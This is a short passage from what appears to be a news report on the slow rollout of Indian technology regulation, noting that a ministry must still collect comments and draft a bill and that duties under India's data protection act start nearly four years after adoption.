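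After the paper, the ministry would still have to collect comments and draft a bill, and Krishnan said in July that he could not predict when any legislation would come out. Even an adopted law can take years to apply in full. The main duties on companies under India's data protection act will start almost four years after its adoption.
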